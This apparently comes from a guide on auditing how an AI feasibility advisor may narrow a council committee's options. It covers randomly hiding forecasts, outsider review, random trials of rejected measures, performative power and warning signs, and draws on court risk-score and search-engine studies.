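Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, models a person who first chooses a set of options and later picks one of them. The set can be worth more to that person than any single option in it, because they may not yet know which will turn out best.

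Suppose two traffic measures are each worth 10 or 0 to the city, with equal chances, and the committee will learn their worth before it chooses one. One measure alone is worth 5 on average. If the two are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one is worth 10, so having both to choose from is worth 7.5 on average. Dropping either one beforehand lowers the average by 2.5, even though neither looked better than the other.

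| How the two measures are related | Number of options | Average value of having both | Cost of dropping one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates that succeed or fail together | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Independent | 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| One succeeds exactly when the other fails | 2 | 10 | 5 |

An option with a low forecast can add more value than an option with a high forecast. If the committee already has a bus lane with a 50% chance of being worth 10, a near-duplicate with the same forecast adds nothing, while an independent measure with a 10% chance of being worth 10 adds 0.5. An advisor that ranked the measures by their forecasts would keep the duplicate and drop the independent measure.

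The extra value disappears if the committee must commit before it learns anything. It also depends on somebody thinking of the circumstances in which each option would be useful. A council that never imagined a fuel shortage would see no value in keeping a cycling scheme in case one happened. Ahn and Sarver (2013) study how to tell when a person has completely overlooked some of the circumstances that arise when they choose.

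An auditor can use both approaches by counting families of measures, then writing down a few possible futures, such as a fuel shortage, a new government grant or a change of party at the next election. For each future, she asks whether the best measure on the shortlist is about as good as the best one on the full list. If it isn't, the shortlist leaves out a better measure for that future, which counting might not reveal.

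### Logging options and hiding some forecasts

The audit starts with a log of every option. Each entry records who suggested the option, what forecast the officer saw, the last document that included the option, and the person or software that removed it. For example, the log might show that the advisor listed the congestion charge on 3 March with a 10% forecast, and that the officer's draft agenda of 5 March omitted it. The log should also record the hours spent preparing each option, since an option can stay on the agenda and still fail because nobody estimated its cost.

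The auditor can tell from the log that the charge disappeared after the forecast, but not whether the forecast was the reason. To find out, the auditor also needs decisions the officer made without seeing any forecasts. The advisor still forecasts the feasibility of every option, but a random draw determines whether the officer sees the forecasts.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. It used a risk score meant to help judges decide whether to release people after an arrest. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released people without cash bail in 705 of 948 cases with the score and 705 of 943 without it.

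The score had almost no overall effect, but there were hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. An average close to zero can hide effects in opposite directions. An auditor should therefore check expensive, unfamiliar and unpopular options separately, because forecasts might push some off the agenda while helping others.

A larger trial, reported in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer effect across 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. When judges had the score, they released about 24% of people without cash bail, compared with 18% when they didn't have it. About 17% of the people whose judges had the score were later arrested or cited for a new offence, compared with 16% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

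The court trials suggest a design for the council, with some changes:

- **Hide all the forecasts in a decision, or none.** The agenda has three slots, so hiding only the charge's forecast would also affect the chances of the measures competing with it.
- **Keep each topic in the same group.** In Utah, a person who was arrested again stayed in the same group. If the congestion charge comes back in the autumn, the officer will remember a forecast she saw in March.
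- **Don't let officers choose whether to see the forecasts.** In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for an AI's advice much less often when money was at stake. If officers did the same, the decisions with and without forecasts would differ in importance as well. The next experiment, with 853 people, took that choice away.

In that research, people who received AI advice were less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong. An officer who would have written "prospects unclear, ask the shopkeepers" may write "unlikely" once she has seen a figure. The auditor can also count how often each phrase appears.

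### Comparing what reaches discussion

The auditor needs to look at which options reach the committee. Counting them would show no narrowing, because every agenda has three slots and three options will usually fill them whether or not the officer sees forecasts. The auditor can easily compare the share of options with low forecasts that reach the committee, and the number of different families of measures that reach it across all the decisions in each group.

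Suppose 40% of options with low forecasts reach discussion when officers don't see the figures, and 20% when they do. The auditor would need about 82 such options in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, or about 164 decisions if each has one such option. A single transport committee might take decades to make that many, but a supplier with hundreds of councils could collect them in a year.

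A supplier whose customers object to having forecasts hidden at random could introduce them in stages. It might draw lots to decide which 50 councils get the forecasts in January and which 50 in July, and compare the two groups' shortlists between those dates. Another substitute is to compare officers who rely heavily on forecasts with those who don't, provided decisions are assigned to officers at random.

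The test works best if it starts before anybody has used the advisor. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, a 2005 paper about search engines, points out that even the owner of the most popular search engine couldn't run a clean experiment, because its earlier rankings have changed which pages are popular. Similarly, if officers have read for three years that congestion charges fail, hiding the forecast in the fourth year won't make them forget it, so the trial would underestimate the advisor's influence.

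### Asking outsiders what is missing

Comparing a group that sees the forecasts with one that doesn't can't reveal a good option that both groups missed. To look for such options, the auditor can ask outsiders, such as bus drivers, traders and transport planners from other cities, to list their own. They should get the council's aims, budget and traffic figures, and write their lists before they see anyone else's.

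Next, the auditor gives the outsiders the shortlists from both groups of decisions, without revealing which officers saw forecasts. For each option missing from a shortlist, the outsiders judge whether it deserved an hour of the committee's time. This is easier to judge than whether the option would have succeeded, and it does not require knowing how the vote would have gone.

If the outsiders think most of the missing options should have been removed, the advisor may have narrowed the choice in a useful way. If they disagree with each other, the auditor should report the disagreement instead of an average, because an option that three out of ten people strongly favour may be worth discussing. Outsiders can also overlook the same options as the council. For example, ten transport planners who trained together might all leave out a car-free weekday.

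### Trying a few rejected options

If the audit finds that low forecasts keep options off the agenda, the council still won't know whether those forecasts were right. The advisor's record has no results for untried options, so somebody has to try a few of them.

Take the 100 options that each had a 10% forecast. The auditor picks ten at random, councils try them properly, and she raises an alarm if at least three succeed. If the true chance is 40%, she will raise the alarm about 83% of the time. If the advisor was right and the chance is 10%, she will raise a false alarm about 7% of the time. Other rules involve different trade-offs:

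| Number of trials | Successes needed for an alarm | Alarm if the true chance is 10% (false alarm) | Alarm if it is 20% | Alarm if it is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 26% | 62% | 95% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 32% | 83% |
| 10 | 4 | 1% | 12% | 62% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 37% | 95% |

Ten trials can catch a large error but will often miss a moderate one. If the true chance is 20%, twice the forecast of 10%, a rule that raises an alarm at three or more successes will miss the error about two thirds of the time, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the forecasts were right.

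The trials can pay for themselves. With the earlier figures, each trial costs £1 million and each success pays £5 million. If the advisor's 10% forecast is right, the ten trials lose £5 million on average. If the true chance is 40%, they gain £10 million on average, and an alarm would lead the councils to try the other 90 options, which are worth another £90 million. Allowing for false alarms and missed errors, the trials are worthwhile if there is more than about a 9% chance that the true figure is 40% rather than 10%.

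These error rates hold only if the auditor chooses at random. If she tries the options that councillors most want to restore, she will probably pick the best ones and make the advisor look more pessimistic than it is. The trials also have to be independent. Ten schemes that start in the same recession may all fail for the same reason, so it is better to spread them over different places and years.

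The people running a trial shouldn't know the forecast, because managers who expect it to fail may hold back their best staff. Each option should get the money and staff that the original question specified.

A similar problem arises in web search, where a new page can stay unpopular because it ranks too low for anyone to find it. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* proposes moving some pages up the rankings at random to find out whether people like them. In the paper's analysis and simulations, this gave good results for many kinds of online community. The same approach would be riskier in traffic planning, where a failed scheme may waste a million pounds rather than a few seconds of someone's time.

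### When an option is too costly or impossible to reverse

No council will build a tram line to check a forecast. It can use substitutes, each of which answers only part of the question.

If the council can undo a measure, a pilot is usually the best test. Stockholm charged drivers for about seven months in 2006. Traffic into and out of the centre fell by roughly a fifth, and the city's voters then narrowly chose to keep the charge, which most residents had opposed beforehand. A pilot like this tests both whether a measure works and whether people will accept it once they have lived with it. But drivers may put up with a temporary charge without changing their habits, and shops won't move because of it, so the long-term effects could differ. A council can't build a temporary tram line, but a fast bus on the same route would show how many people want to make the journey.

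Studying other cities costs less, but cities that adopted a charge may have had better conditions for it. The most useful comparison is between cities that narrowly adopted a charge and cities that narrowly rejected one, since they probably started under similar conditions. The auditor should also look for failures, because a city that scrapped its charge may have published nothing about it.

Simulation can replace real trials if the people who write it know well enough how the public will react. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can then test as many versions of a forecasting model as it likes without affecting the real world. A good traffic model may predict drivers' routes well enough for this, but not whether traders will go to court or councillors will back down. If the simulation's writers guess those reactions from old records, they may build in the same pessimism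 that the auditor wants to test.

For a few options, none of this will help. The log should describe the forecasts for those options as untested, even if the advisor has a good record on others.

### How far a forecaster can move people

Hiding forecasts shows how much the advisor's current figures affect the shortlist. An auditor may also want to know how much the supplier could change decisions if it published different figures. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a general measure of how far a company can move people by changing its algorithm:

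P = the largest value, over all the changes f the company could make, of the average gap between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here u is one of the people affected, z(u) is that person's current behaviour or result, and z_f(u) is what it would be after the change. For the advisor, u could be a council and z(u) the chance that its congestion charge passes. If every council reacts like the one in the main example, raising the forecast from 10% to 70% raises that chance by 60 percentage points, so the supplier's performative power is 0.6.

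The result of the test depends on which changes to the forecast the auditor considers. With the weaker response g(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, the correct forecast is 20%. A supplier that published 100% instead could raise the true chance to 60%, a power of 0.4. If the auditor considers only changes of up to ten points in the forecast, the power falls to 0.05. The auditor should therefore report which changes the test covers.

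Because the measure averages the size of the gaps, opposite effects don't cancel. If a change raises the charge's chance by ten percentage points in half of the councils and lowers it by ten in the others, the average effect is zero but the power is at least 0.1. An experiment usually measures only average effects, and it tests only some of the changes the supplier could make. Its result is therefore a minimum for the supplier's power, and a small effect from one change doesn't prove that this power is small.

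In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most power and that tailoring decisions to individuals increases that power. When two companies offer perfect substitutes, both may have no power. This supports using a second advisor that runs on a different model, but the result depends on people being able to switch to an equally good service.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) estimated the performative power of search engines in *An engine not a camera*. They gave more than 80 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66%. The effect on Bing seemed larger, but the participants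 used it too little for a precise estimate.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66% figure to estimate how much of a price-comparison site's traffic Google could influence. They suppose that 80% of the site's visitors from search engines come through Google, that 70% of those come when the site is in the top two results, and that the effect in second place is 80% of the effect in first. Multiplying these by the 66% figure gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%. They call this a conservative minimum, but three of the four numbers are assumptions, so the example mainly shows how to do the calculation.

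Clicking on a link takes much less thought than planning a congestion charge, so the 42% is weak evidence about feasibility forecasts. The method is still useful because the researchers didn't need Google's permission. An auditor could write a similar extension, without the supplier's cooperation, that hides the advisor's percentages in randomly chosen decisions or reorders the options.

### Warning signs

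Some signs of narrowing appear in ordinary records. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation, and decisions made without forecasts help to show whether narrowing or something else caused it.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts grow more accurate after the council starts using them | The supplier improved the model, or the questions became easier | See whether accuracy also rose in decisions where officers didn't see the forecasts |
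| The same few options fill one shortlist after another | The problem and the budget haven't changed, and those options are the best | Compare shortlists from decisions without forecasts, and ask outsiders what is missing |
| Different councils drop the same options on one model's advice | The options are bad everywhere, or a national law blocks them | Look at similar councils that use another model or none |

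Naito and Shirado saw the first sign in their two-box game, where the AI's accuracy rose although its predictions never changed. The players' estimates of its accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout, so asking users whether an advisor has improved may not reveal the change.

Accuracy can also rise because of events unrelated to the advisor. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes that a model causes from outside changes, such as an ageing population. If the government abolishes grants for congestion charges, more charges will fail everywhere, and a pessimistic advisor's forecasts will become more accurate even for councils that have never used it.

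Identical rejections are the hardest sign to interpret. Suppose each of 20 councils has a 70% chance of dropping the charge. If they decided independently, the chance of all 20 dropping it would be less than one in a thousand. But councils share laws, newspapers and political parties, so they would often agree even without an advisor. Comparing them with councils that use another model is therefore more informative than counting rejections, though even those councils may follow their neighbours.

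Fybish and Susnjak also report that feedback between a model and its surroundings may become visible only after people have used the model for some time. An audit that finds no narrowing in the first month is therefore weak evidence that there will be none in the third year. The council should keep hiding forecasts in a small share of decisions for as long as it uses the advisor.
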